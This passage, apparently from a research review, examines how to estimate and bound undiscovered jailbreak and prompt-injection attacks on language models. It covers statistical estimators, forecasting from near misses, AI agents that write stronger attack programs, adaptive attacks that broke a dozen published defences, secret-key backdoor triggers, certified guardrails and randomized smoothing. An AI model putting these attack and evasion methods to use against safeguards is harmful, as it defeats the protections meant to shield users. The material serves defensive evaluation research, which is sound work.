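Estimates of undiscovered attacks on language models depend heavily on the search method. AutoPI stopped finding new techniques late in its rewriting search, so a Good-Turing estimate from those later successes would have been close to zero. That estimate would have been correct for more rewriting but far too low for other kinds of attack, because AutoPI's taxonomy sweep succeeded with at least 11 techniques that the rewriting never used.

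### Whose next attack?

An estimate applies to the next draw from the same source as the sample. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) make this point about software releases in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*. They use the same fraction, f₁/n, and count each report from a beta tester as a draw. If the beta testers behave like future users, this estimates the chance that the next user encounters an undiscovered defect. The same calculation on a fuzzer's results estimates the chance that the fuzzer's next test finds a new defect, which shows little about what users will encounter.

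A red team's 6% therefore applies to that team's next success, if it keeps working in the same way. It doesn't apply to criminals, who may prefer other techniques, or to an expert who has studied the model's defences. Similarly, Spangher and colleagues say their count of prompt fragments covers those their sampling had not yet drawn, but not "what no sampling process could ever find".

The data must also record every encounter, including repeats. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas warn against using a curated list that has one entry per defect. In an attack library with the duplicates removed, every type appears once, so the Good-Turing estimate is 100%, however thorough the search was. A sweep that tries each technique only once has the same problem.

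Reweighting can also help here. Li and colleagues weight each new failure by the ratio of how common the task is in real use to how common it is in the test. They need to know this ratio for every task and to put a maximum on it. A developer may be able to do this for ordinary users, but rarely for attackers, who can change their methods in response to the defences.

The model also has to stay the same. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas describe their estimate as a snapshot of the current software. If a developer fixes the model against the 30 known types of attack, the fixes may block some undiscovered attacks and make others possible, so the team needs a new sample.

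### What counts as one type

Like coverage percentages, these estimates depend on how finely the tester divides attacks into types. The same 200 successes can support very different results:

| How the tester groups the 200 successes | Types | Appear once | Appear twice | Chance that the next success is new | Estimated minimum number of types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By broad class | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 6 |
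| By technique | 30 | 12 | 6 | 6% | 42 |
| By exact wording | 200 | 200 | 0 | 100% | 20,100 |

The last row uses a variant of Chao1 for samples in which no type appears twice. All of these figures are valid, because another successful attack is unlikely to belong to a new class but almost certain to have new wording.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) demonstrate the effect in *Blind-Spot Mass* with data from movement sensors. They measure the blind spot as the total probability of "states" that appear in the data fewer than a chosen number of times. When they defined a state by the wearer's activity alone, one public dataset contained 14 states. Adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the movement's intensity gave 78. The blind spot grew each time, although the data were the same. With a still finer definition, about 95% of the probability was in states that appeared fewer than five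 times, and data on hospital admissions gave a similar figure.

Pal and colleagues introduce their measure as a form of Good-Turing estimation, but they calculate these results from each state's share of the sample. A state that never appeared has a share of zero, so the 95% covers only states that did appear. For the 200 attacks, the same calculation would give 6% for the types that appeared at most once. Good-Turing estimation gives 12%, made up of 6% for types that appeared once (2f₂/n) and 6% for types that never appeared.

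One sensible way to define a type is by the fix it needs. Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new if the fixes for earlier failures would not have prevented it. The 6% would then be the chance that the next successful attack needs a new fix, which is what a developer wants to know. This definition is harder to apply, because someone has to judge whether a fix would have worked.

Labelling errors matter most for rare types. If a labeller wrongly puts one common attack in a category of its own, f₁, the number of types seen exactly once, rises by one. Such errors are likely, because the model and the human often disagreed about techniques in the PIAtlas labels. The simple formulas also allow only one type per attack, so they don't suit attacks that combine techniques. *STADS* includes a second model for inputs that belong to several species, but Böhme's experiments tested only the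 simpler one.

### Why rare types limit every estimate

Suppose two models look equally weak in a test. The first has no undiscovered attack types, but on the second, one successful attack in 1,000 is of a type the team hasn't seen. Another 200 successful attacks on the second model would include none of these types 82% of the time, so the team usually couldn't tell the models apart. The results would also look the same whether the hidden 0.1% was a single type or a million extremely rare ones, so no method can give an upper limit on the number of types without further assumptions.

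Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas cite a general result that no method can estimate the missing mass consistently without assumptions about how common the rarest types are. Consistently here means that the error, relative to the missing mass itself, disappears as the sample grows. This is compatible with the bound by McAllester and Ortiz, whose margin shrinks with more data, because that margin is in percentage points. As testing continues, both the estimate and the true missing mass approach zero, but one can remain several times the other.

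The relative error matters because attackers make many attempts. If the chance that the next successful attack is of a new type is 0.1% but is estimated at 0.01%, the estimate is off by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But over 1,000 further successes, the chance of at least one new type would be 63%, not the 10% the estimate implies.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call f₁/n a conservative upper bound, but it is one only on average and can be too low in a particular test. In their simulation of 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true figure averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was below the true figure in 47% of the samples.

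### When nothing has succeeded

None of the three methods is informative about a model that no attack has succeeded against. Good-Turing becomes zero divided by zero. Chao1 and Chapman's formula both give a total of zero, which looks like a finding but is the same for every such model.

The method of Li and colleagues gives an upper limit on the chance that the next test produces a failure, even when none has been found, because it counts every test and not only the failures. After 1,000 independent tests with no failure, that limit is about 0.5%. The rule of three gives 0.3% for the same results. The first limit is higher because it remains valid when testers can check the results at any time and stop. Neither figure is an estimate of how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered.

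Böhme's *Assurance in Software Testing* suggests classifying all behaviours instead of only the faults. If no fault has appeared, the first one will be a new kind of behaviour, so it can't be more likely than new behaviour in general. A red team could sort the replies in a passed test into kinds, such as flat refusals, safe alternatives and vague partial answers. If 1,000 replies fall into 40 kinds and five of those appear only once, the estimated chance of a new kind is 0.5%, and the chance of a harmful reply should be no higher. But this estimate has no stated confidence level, so here it adds little to the rule of three. Böhme notes that it also covers only faults that the checking program can recognise.

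### Forecasting from near misses

A failed attack may have come close to working. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this to make forecasts from tests in which no attack succeeded. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that a reply shows the harmful behaviour.

The forecast concerns the highest elicitation probability among n queries. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score,

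ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict rare floods, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

which is a straight line. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the highest score among n queries, they set S to 1/n and solve for ψ:

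ψ = −(ln n + b) / a.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the best one works once in 10,000 tries and the tenth best once in a million. For simplicity, draw the line through those two points alone. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies −ln p by two-thirds:

| Queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (from the test) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (from the test) |
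| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 (forecast) |

If each query got one reply, this model would almost certainly pass the 1,000-query test. An attacker with 100,000 similar queries could expect the best one to work within about 60 tries. Weaker queries add to the risk, because sending 1,000 queries once each, when each works once in 10,000 tries, gives nearly a 10% chance of at least one harmful reply.

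To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write large numbers of queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, on two Claude models and their base versions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict 90,000. Some misses were very large, and the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a normal curve to all the scores, was wrong by a factor of about 250 on average. Underestimates, the more dangerous error, made up 34% of the new method's forecasts and 72% of the simpler one's.

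In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword, which is easier than judging whole replies. They could read that probability directly from the model's calculations, but an outside tester who sees only replies would need about a million of them to see one success from a query that works once in a million tries. The forecast is also based on only ten queries, so a different test set could give a noticeably different line.

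Later work has tried to make such forecasts more efficient and more accurate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) introduces a more efficient way to measure each query's risk and applies extreme value theory to the results. Its data consist of 309 harmful requests with 25 paraphrases of each, divided at random into 30% for the test and 70% for the forecast. If the division was by paraphrase, nearly every request had versions in both parts, so the method mostly had to predict the risk of new wordings of requests it had already measured. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes the model so that forecasts of its worst results become more accurate. This could help a developer plan, but it does not necessarily make the model fail less often.

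All these forecasts assume that future queries will resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues assume that both sets come from the same distribution, and they consider only attackers who don't adapt. Suppose one query in 100,000 uses a technique that always works. A test of 1,000 queries will miss that technique 99% of the time, and a line fitted to the other queries contains no information about it. If an attacker then uses the technique in every query, every query will succeed, whatever the forecast was.

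## Do results on known attacks carry over to new ones?

A forecast based on failed attacks can't account for a technique that the test left out. But if people mostly build new attacks from ideas that testers already know, a broad test can be informative about attacks that nobody has written yet.

A pass carries over to new attacks only if they reuse known parts and a model that resists those parts also resists new combinations of them. A model might resist role-play and translation separately, yet comply when an attacker combines the two. There is much better evidence that attackers reuse known parts than that models resist new combinations of them.

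### Explaining new jailbreaks with old skills

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason to hope that results carry over. It treats jailbreaks as mixtures of reusable "skills", which correspond roughly to techniques. According to *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), its main finding is that later attacks often reuse and recombine skills found in earlier ones.

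He and colleagues adapted the method, called dictionary learning, to prompt injection. A language model reads each successful attack and writes a short explanation of its strategy. A second model turns the explanation into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An algorithm then looks for a small set of vectors, called primitives, that it can combine a few at a time to approximate each explanation's vector. Two attacks that share a strategy should therefore share primitives even if their wording differs. A language model then names each primitive by summarising the five attacks most closely tied to it.

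To find out whether the old primitives explain a new attack, the researchers choose the weights z₁ to z_k that minimise

½‖x − Vz‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |z_k|),

where x is the vector for the new attack, the columns of V are the k primitives, and z holds the weight on each. The first term is small when the weighted mixture comes close to the new attack. The second penalises mixtures of many primitives, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A language model then reads the descriptions of the five primitives with the largest weights and scores, from 1 to 5, how fully they account for the attack. This scoring scheme comes from Dabas and colleagues.

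A high score shows that an attack looks familiar once someone has described it, which is a weaker result than predicting it. The score also depends on how broad the primitives are, much as coverage depends on the taxonomy. A primitive such as "makes the request look legitimate" would partly explain most prompt injections but would give little help in predicting whether a model will resist the next one.

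*Adversarial Déjà Vu* also tested training. Damianakis and Psounis report that it found models resisted unseen jailbreaks better when the same number of training examples covered more skills.

He and colleagues looked for a similar effect in prompt injection. They trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning, once with a reward for success alone and once with an added reward for injections that the known primitives explained poorly. They split each run into phases and trained a fresh copy of the target model on the attacks from each phase. They then tested every copy on ChatInject, a family of injections they had kept out of training:

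| Attacker's reward | How well known strategies explain its attacks (first phase to last) | ASR of ChatInject on the trained model (first phase to last) |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0.80 to 0.86 | 20% to 25% |
| Success and novelty | 0.78 to 0.66 | 50% to 20% |

With the novelty reward, the attacks became less familiar and the models trained on them became more robust. But that run started from a much worse position, and its final 20% only matched what the other run achieved in its first phase. The result is consistent with the idea that variety helps, but it is not strong evidence for it.

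### AI agents that design attacks

If AI agents can invent attacks, new attacks may no longer resemble the ones people have published. *Claudini* (2026) reports an early test of whether they can. The researchers gave coding agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, 33 published programs that search for text to add to a prompt, along with the programs' past results and a script for scoring new programs. The agents had to write a better program, test it and repeat, without human involvement. All these programs need access to the target's internal calculations, so an outsider can't run them directly against a closed commercial model.

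| Target | Test | ASR of best existing program | ASR of best agent-written program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a safety filter | 40 held-out harmful requests | 48% | 80% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B, trained to resist prompt injection | 50 held-out instructions | 82% | 100% |

The second result is more surprising because the agents had developed those programs on three unrelated models, where the goal was to make each model produce random text. They had never worked on Meta-SecAlign or on prompt injection.

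The researchers then traced the sources of the agents' ideas. Most progress came from merging published methods and adjusting their settings. In one run of 124 versions, the best program descended from a merger of two earlier ones, and 46 versions changed only the merged program's settings. New ideas were rare, and most were ways to restart a stuck search. The researchers saw no fundamental novelty, but they call this a lower bound on what agents can do. Their set-up required an agent to run a complete attack to test any idea, whereas a human researcher can explore half-formed ones.

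Taking away most of the library made the agents much less effective. The researchers measured this with a loss, which falls as the target becomes more likely to produce the chosen text. Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 with the full library and 2.12 when it started with one published method. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 1.06 and 6.03. Even with the smaller library, the agents had internet access, and Opus used it to find another published method. The comparison therefore shows how much these agents relied on earlier work, but not what they would invent without any.

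*Claudini* therefore supports the view that new attacks are mostly recombinations, but it also shows that recombinations can do much better than the published attacks. On the safety filter, the best published program succeeded 48% of the time. An agent-written program that merged two published methods reached 75%, and another that combined a published method with one of the agent's own ideas for freeing a stuck search reached 80%. A developer who had tried all 33 published programs would have seriously underestimated what a slightly better one could do.

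Published ideas can also help an attacker model that writes its own prompts. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* used GPT-4o to extract the main insights from a large collection of jailbreak papers, then used those insights to start training an attacker. The attacker's first version succeeded 73% of the time against one defended model and 57% against another.

### Defences that passed, then failed

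Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, using either a fixed set of attacks or a search program not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues let the attacker adapt to each defence and use a lot of computing power. They used four approaches: search guided by the model's internal calculations, reinforcement learning, repeated rewriting by a language model, and a public competition with more than 500 participants. For each defence, they picked the approach they thought most likely to work. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

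Two of the defences change how an AI agent receives outside text. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. On the AgentDojo benchmark, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. People in the competition found another 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so errors by an automatic judge are unlikely to explain the gap.

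Three other defences give more direct evidence on whether results carry over, because their developers trained models on collections of attacks, hoping the models would also resist unseen ones. A reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded against one of them, StruQ, in every case tested. Another, Meta-SecAlign, failed at least 95% of the time, according to Damianakis and Psounis.

Nasr and colleagues say that existing attack ideas were enough for this when applied carefully and adapted to the defence. For defences that only change the prompt, they saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with the defence and without it. Those defences apparently blocked particular texts but left the underlying techniques usable. So even if *Adversarial Déjà Vu* is right that new attacks reuse old skills, a model that passes a test on old attacks could still fail on new ones.

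These figures don't estimate how often real attackers succeed, because Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with large resources and tested each defence by itself, while companies often combine several. The tests used different benchmarks, so the results can't be used to rank the defences either. Newer models can also resist attacks much better. AutoPI, for example, succeeded in only six of 97 scenarios against Claude Haiku 5.5.

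He and colleagues found a smaller gap when they compared fixed and adaptive attacks on seven defences. On the open model Qwen3-4B, the highest attack success rate for each defence averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Part of that rise may come from the choice of cases. They ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases, but to save money they ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 cases selected as vulnerable.

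The pattern is older than language models. Nasr and colleagues recall that researchers regularly published defences for image classifiers, which others then broke with variants of simple, known attacks. Training a classifier to resist one kind of distortion also often gave it little protection against another, which researchers called the problem of unforeseen attacks.

### A known technique, used harder

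A known attack can also defeat a model that passed a red-team test. In the earlier figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Damianakis and Psounis take from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the model withstood the general attacker in 60% of scenarios, but withstood the attacker restricted to a form of structural spoofing in only 36%.

Both attackers faced the same scenarios. The general attacker broke 40% of them, and the restricted attacker, which used only one technique, broke 64%. At least 24% of the scenarios therefore withstood the general attacker but not the restricted one. That is at least two in five of the 60% that the general attacker failed to break.

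Damianakis and Psounis give the number of attempts (150) only for the general attacker, so a larger budget could explain some of the difference. Even so, the general attacker's failures were a poor guide to how the model would handle a technique that attacker could already use, and they would presumably be a worse guide to a technique nobody had thought of.

How an attack is presented can matter as much as how persistent the attacker is. Damianakis and Psounis also cite an experiment with GPT-4o in which one data-leak attack never succeeded in its original form but succeeded up to 100% of the time after the attackers reframed it.

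### Hiding attacks from the defence

Researchers can measure how far protection carries over by holding some attacks back. They sort the attacks into families, develop the defence using some of the families, and then test it on the others. Families differ in strength, so they also need to run every attack on the undefended model. The protection against a family can then be written as

protection = 1 − ASR with the defence / ASR without it.

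Protection is 100% if the defence stops every attack that used to work, 0% if it makes no difference, and negative if it makes the model weaker.

The earlier example of training that made an unfamiliar attack family more effective comes from a test of this kind by He and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-4B on fixed injections plus others from an attacker model, then tried attacks that the training had left out:

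| Attacks left out of training | ASR before training | ASR after training | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One family, InjecAgent | 25.7% | 30.7% | −19% |
| Average over unseen fixed attacks | 33.3% | 19.6% | 41% |
| Adaptive search | 57.5% | 40.0% | 30% |

If InjecAgent had been the only held-out test, the training would have appeared to do harm. But for the same trained model, the average success rate of unseen attacks fell by more than a third. He and colleagues stress the failure on InjecAgent, which is a real warning, but on average the training carried over to some extent.

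The increase on InjecAgent is also fairly small, from 108 successes to 129 in 420 cases. If the two sets of results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 percentage points, so chance could explain much of the rise. Using the same cases before and after training makes the comparison more precise, but how much more precise depends on how many cases changed result in each direction.

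Attack success rates may have fallen partly because the model became less capable. After training, it completed 49.5% of ordinary tasks with no attack present, down from 61.9%. A model that is worse at using its tools will also carry out fewer of an attacker's instructions, so a held-out test should report performance on harmless tasks alongside the attack success rate.

He and colleagues then trained the model to reason about whether each action followed from the user's request, instead of looking for signs of an attack. An attacker can reword an injection endlessly but can't change what the user asked for. The average attack success rate on unseen fixed attacks fell to 4.2% (87% protection). Against adaptive search, it fell to 27.5% (52% protection). Performance on ordinary tasks partly recovered, to 54.6%. The defence carried over well to attacks it had not seen, but testing it only on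 fixed attacks would have greatly overstated its protection against an attacker who could respond.

Their finished defence, ReTA, combines this reasoning with varied training attacks and reinforcement learning. They tested it on two models with six adaptive attack methods and 40 cases per method. The attacks succeeded on average 2.92% of the time on one model and 3.75% on the other, or seven and nine times in 240 cases. This is the best evidence here that resistance can extend beyond the attacks used in training. No method reached 10% on either model, which means at most three successes in 40 cases. Three in 40 is still compatible with a true rate as high as about 18%, at 95% confidence. The six search methods are also not necessarily six kinds of attack, because different methods can end up using the same techniques.

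### How different is the held-out family?

A held-out test is more demanding the more its attacks differ from those the developer trained on. The easiest version holds out new wordings of the same attacks. Damianakis and Psounis conjecture that paraphrasing connects attacks that share a technique, while attacks built on different techniques are too far apart for small changes to connect. If they are right, a model could resist thousands of unseen paraphrases without having faced a new kind of attack. The conjecture is difficult to check exhaustively, since there are about 10²⁵⁰ possible texts of just 50 tokens (words or parts of words).

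Results are less encouraging for new attacks that differ more from the known ones. Damianakis and Psounis cite HarmBench's finding that training a model on attacks protects it least against attacks unlike those it trained on. The model in that case, R2D2, had learned to resist one search program. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) later broke R2D2 on 100% of requests, as judged by GPT-4, with a simpler attack that they could adjust to the target.

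GPT-5.6 showed the same effect of distance. It resisted every old competition attack but only slightly more than half of the attacks in one of the sets OpenAI had held back.

Attack families with different names can be similar. InjecAgent is named after a benchmark rather than a way of constructing attacks. All its templates in the PIAtlas comparison use instruction manipulation, as do nearly all the other benchmark templates. The InjecAgent texts were new to He and colleagues' model, but their class of attack probably wasn't. The test showed that protection can fail to carry over even between fairly similar attacks, but it left open what would happen with a class that was new to the model.

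Holding out a whole class of attack is hard because most attacks combine several classes. To keep obfuscation out of a defence's training data, the researchers would have to remove every example that contains it, even as a minor part. In the public benchmarks, that would mean dropping about 5% of the templates. Removing instruction manipulation in the same way would leave almost nothing to train on.

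Testing the claim about recombination requires a different split. A team could train a model on each technique separately, then test it on combinations that never appeared in training. If the model resisted nearly all of them, that would be good evidence that resistance to individual techniques extends to new combinations. The six PIAtlas classes form only 15 pairs, so a team could hold out each pair in turn. The team would also need to show that the combinations work on an undefended model.

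Families can also be formed without taxonomy labels. Damianakis and Psounis had a language model represent attack templates by how they were constructed instead of by the content of the request, and then grouped similar ones automatically. The groups' agreement with the PIAtlas labels was about halfway between chance and a perfect match. Holding out whole groups of this kind could be a second check on whether a result depends on how the families are defined.

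### Holding out the future

Splitting attacks by date comes closer to the situation a developer faces. The developer may use any attack known before a certain day, and the tester uses only those that appeared afterwards. This also helps outsiders, who usually can't see a company's training data. A technique invented after a model's release cannot have been in that data, though one published after release may have circulated privately for months beforehand.

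The dictionary work of Dabas and colleagues compares later attacks with earlier ones, but it measures how much they resemble each other. A date test of robustness would have to measure whether models that resisted the earlier attacks also resisted the later ones. SecAlign gives a rough idea of how such a test could turn out. Its developers trained a model on two simple types of injection and reported that it resisted stronger ones that were not in its training data. Damianakis and Psounis note that adaptive attackers later broke its successor, Meta-SecAlign. The original held-out result could have been correct and still a poor forecast, because the attacks available to hold out were weaker than the ones that followed.

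Later attacks are often stronger than earlier ones, because researchers tend to publish attacks that work on current models and have better tools each year. Testers therefore still need the undefended model for comparison. Suppose attacks from before the cut-off succeed 2% of the time on a defended model and 40% on the undefended version, while attacks from afterwards succeed 12% and 60% of the time. The success rate on the defended model has risen sixfold, but the defence still cuts the success rate by 80%, compared with 95% before. If it still cut the rate by 95%, stronger attacks alone would have raised the success rate on the defended model to 3%, so most of the increase comes from the defence working less well on new attacks.

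The tester should also let some of the later attackers adapt to the model. A public attack written for another company's product may fail because of a problem that its author could fix in an afternoon. A test that replays the attack unchanged can therefore miss that the underlying idea works on the model, which is what the developer needs to know.

Whichever split the researchers choose, the number of attack classes limits what they can conclude. Testing on each of the six PIAtlas classes in turn, with a newly trained model each time, gives only six observations, even if each includes thousands of attacks. If the defence held against all six, and the six were a random sample of all possible classes, up to 39% of classes could still defeat it, at 95% confidence. But the six are the classes people have already discovered, not a random sample, and others may remain undiscovered because they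 are unlike these six.

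## Can anything be guaranteed about unseen attacks?

A held-out test shows how well a defence works against attacks its developers didn't train on, but it covers only attacks that someone has supplied. Test results alone guarantee nothing about an attack that nobody has tried. To get a guarantee, a tester has to add an assumption about future attacks, or a developer has to build the system so that a successful attack can do little harm.

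### Two models with the same results

The argument has four steps:

1. A tester sends a model any finite number of attacks, and the model resists them all.
2. Imagine a second model that gives the same replies to those attacks but complies with any harmful request containing one particular phrase, which the tester never used.
3. The two models produce identical results, so any method that looks only at the results must reach the same verdict on both.
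4. The verdict "no untested attack works" is false for the second model. A method that reaches this verdict after a pass will therefore be wrong about some models, however many attacks the tester sent.

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) proves a related result about a gatekeeper that decides whether an AI assistant's programs may run. One example program searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It performs a forbidden action only if it finds an exception. The program did nothing wrong in test runs of up to a million steps, but proving it safe would require proving the conjecture, which longer runs can't do. A single forbidden action would be enough to prove it unsafe.

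In practice, a model accepts only texts up to some maximum length, so the number of possible attacks is finite, but trying them all still isn't feasible. Pérez-Acle finds the same problem with programs. A time limit makes every rule checkable, but for some programs, a checker that is always right must run for nearly the full limit.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, puts numbers on the argument. Two models behave identically except on certain "trigger" inputs, which make up a share ε of the test distribution and a larger share δ of real use. A self-driving car tested mostly in dry weather and sold to someone in a snowy region would be in this position. From m random test inputs, the tester estimates how often the model will cause harm in use. For at least one of the two models, the average error of that estimate is at least

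(δL/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ,

where L is the difference in the rate of harm between triggers and other inputs. Suppose triggers make up one in 10,000 test inputs but half of real use, and the unsafe model always causes harm on triggers and never elsewhere. After 1,000 draws, the error is still at least 11 percentage points.

Choosing each query based on earlier replies doesn't help if triggers are scattered at random, because every query then has the same chance of hitting one. With triggers at one in 100,000, a thousand queries have at most a 1% chance of finding any. Real weaknesses are not scattered at random, though, and attackers can often use a near miss to decide where to look next, so adaptive testing can still be useful. Srivastava also describes a trigger that only the holder of a secret key can construct. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no tester with realistic computing power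 could tell a model with this trigger from a safe one, but the key holder could set the trigger off every time.

### What the argument leaves open

Random sampling still puts a bound on the average success rate for a fixed distribution of attacks, but that bound doesn't apply to an attacker who chooses what to send. The second model's secret phrase might turn up once in a billion random draws, but an attacker who knew it would succeed every time.

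Even the limit on the average assumes that the developer did not train the model on the test inputs. Talwar (2026) drops this assumption in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* and finds that a tester who sees only the model's outputs on the test set can evaluate it accurately only when nearly all the probability falls on a small number of inputs. In that case, a model that has memorised the right answers to the test also behaves well on almost every other input it will meet. Attacks written in ordinary language are far too varied to meet this condition.

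The four steps show that the second model is possible, but not that it is likely. Pérez-Acle simulated 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the cases that defeat a gatekeeper are adversarial rather than typical. A tester with good reason to think hidden weaknesses are rare can still treat a pass as evidence. But people do attack language models, and each newly discovered jailbreak causes a model that passed earlier tests to fail.

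The argument also doesn't rule out proofs based on a model's internal workings, because the two models would differ inside. Srivastava proposes a probe, a program that reads the model's internal state and detects when a trigger is active. If the probe is right 90% of the time, both on triggers and on other inputs, about 62,000 samples of real use and the same number of test inputs are enough to estimate the rate of harm to within 5 percentage points, at 95% confidence. But a tester with samples of real use could score the model's replies to them directly, and would need only about 740 for the same precision. The improvement over ordinary testing comes from knowing what future inputs look like, and a tester preparing for unknown attackers doesn't know that.

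### Future attacks from the same source

Testers can restore a guarantee by assuming that future attacks will come from the same distribution as a labelled collection they already have. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau et al., 2026) uses this assumption to certify a guardrail, here a language model that reads each message and decides whether to block it. The procedure searches for written instructions that make the guardrail let through as many harmless messages as possible while missing no more than a stated share of attacks. In the paper's experiments, it has at most a 10% chance of certifying instructions that break this limit.

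In the simpler of their two methods, a program writes 20 sets of instructions using one part of the data. The researchers then test each set on separate attacks and calculate a Clopper-Pearson upper limit on its miss rate. With 20 candidates, one could easily look good by luck, so the researchers allow each only a twentieth of the total permitted chance of error. To certify a miss rate of at most 10%, a single set of instructions fixed in advance would have to block 22 attacks out of 22. Each of the 20 candidates has to block 51 out of 51, or do comparably well on a larger sample. The researchers then pick the qualifying candidate that lets through the largest number of harmless messages.

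This method found nothing it could certify in four of 12 prompt-injection settings. The other method rewrites the instructions in response to earlier results, while restricting what the search can learn about the held-out attacks so that it can't tailor the instructions to them. It succeeded in all 12. With GPT-5.4-mini as the guardrail, it produced these results on BIPIA, a set of prompt injections:

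| Permitted miss rate | Attacks missed in the final test | Harmless messages let through |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 78% |
| 20% | 14% | 85% |
| 30% | 18% | 89% |

Every certified set of instructions in the study stayed within its limit on fresh data. But Jawad and colleagues warn that a change in the mix of attacks, the users or the model behind the guardrail can invalidate the certificate, and that it doesn't cover attackers who adapt. Even an attacker who stays within the distribution can keep trying. At a miss rate of 10%, the chance that at least one of ten independently drawn attacks gets through is 65%.

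Jawad and colleagues tested an attacker who could make up to 100 attempts with each attack, using GPT-4o-mini as the guardrail. With the instructions certified at 10%, no more than 7% of attacks got through even once. With instructions from an optimiser that had no risk limit, 80% had got through by the 40th attempt. The certified instructions also blocked 42% of harmless messages, which must account for some of their resistance. The researchers treat the result as a check on robustness, not as part of the guarantee.

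### Attacks that small edits break

Another approach covers only attacks that differ in limited ways from a harmless or easily refused input, but it makes no assumption about how often each attack occurs. Randomized smoothing, a method that began with image classifiers, runs a model on many randomly altered copies of an input and takes a vote among the outputs. If the alterations usually stop the attack from working, the winning output will usually be safe.

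*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applied this to jailbreaks in which a search program adds a string of characters to a harmful request. The method makes N copies of the prompt, randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each, and sends all the copies to the model. A judge marks which replies are harmful, and the method returns a reply that agrees with the majority, counting a tie as safe.

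The guarantee requires the added string to be "k-unstable", which means that the attack fails whenever at least k of the string's characters have changed and works otherwise. If a is the chance that one altered copy gets a safe reply, the defence succeeds with probability

C(N, t) aᵗ(1 − a)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over every t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured whether attacks really stop working at some fixed number of changes. On two small open models, success rates fell gradually and never quite reached zero. For one attack on Llama 2 7B, they fitted the curve

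success rate after k changes ≈ 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

They therefore proposed a weaker premise, under which an attack may still work with probability up to ε after k or more changes. Their example sets k at 6 and ε at 5%. The prompt has 240 characters, of which the last 100 are the added string, and the defence changes 24 characters at random. The chance that at least six of these fall in the string is 97.8%. One altered copy is therefore safe with probability at least

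a = 0.95 × 0.978 ≈ 0.929.

According to the formula, a vote among three copies is safe at least 98.6% of the time, and a vote among ten copies is safe more than 99.99% of the time.

These figures are too optimistic if ε is an average over many attacks, which is how Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate it. Suppose 5% of the added strings still work after any six changes and the other 95% never do. The average is 5%, but every copy of a surviving string works, so the vote never stops it, and using more copies can't raise the defence's success rate above 95%. The formula needs ε to hold for each attack separately, and a tester can check that only for attacks they already have.

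SmoothLLM worked well against the attacks it was designed for. Strings from one search program succeeded 98% of the time against an undefended Vicuna model, and less than 1% of the time once SmoothLLM used more than six copies. Against PAIR, whose attacks are written in ordinary language, it only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. Changing a few letters in a persuasive paragraph rarely changes its meaning. The defence also multiplies the number of model calls by the number of copies, and it can make the model less useful. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

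A stronger kind of certificate covers every possible edit up to a certain size, whether or not the resulting attack is fragile. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide a random part of the user's text in each copy and let the copies vote on whether to refuse. An attacker who changes R tokens can affect only the copies in which at least one of those tokens is visible. If h is the share of copies in which none is visible, the attacker controls at most 1 − h of the votes. Each vote that switches sides reduces the lead by two, so the decision is safe from such edits if

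lead of the winning side > 2(1 − h).

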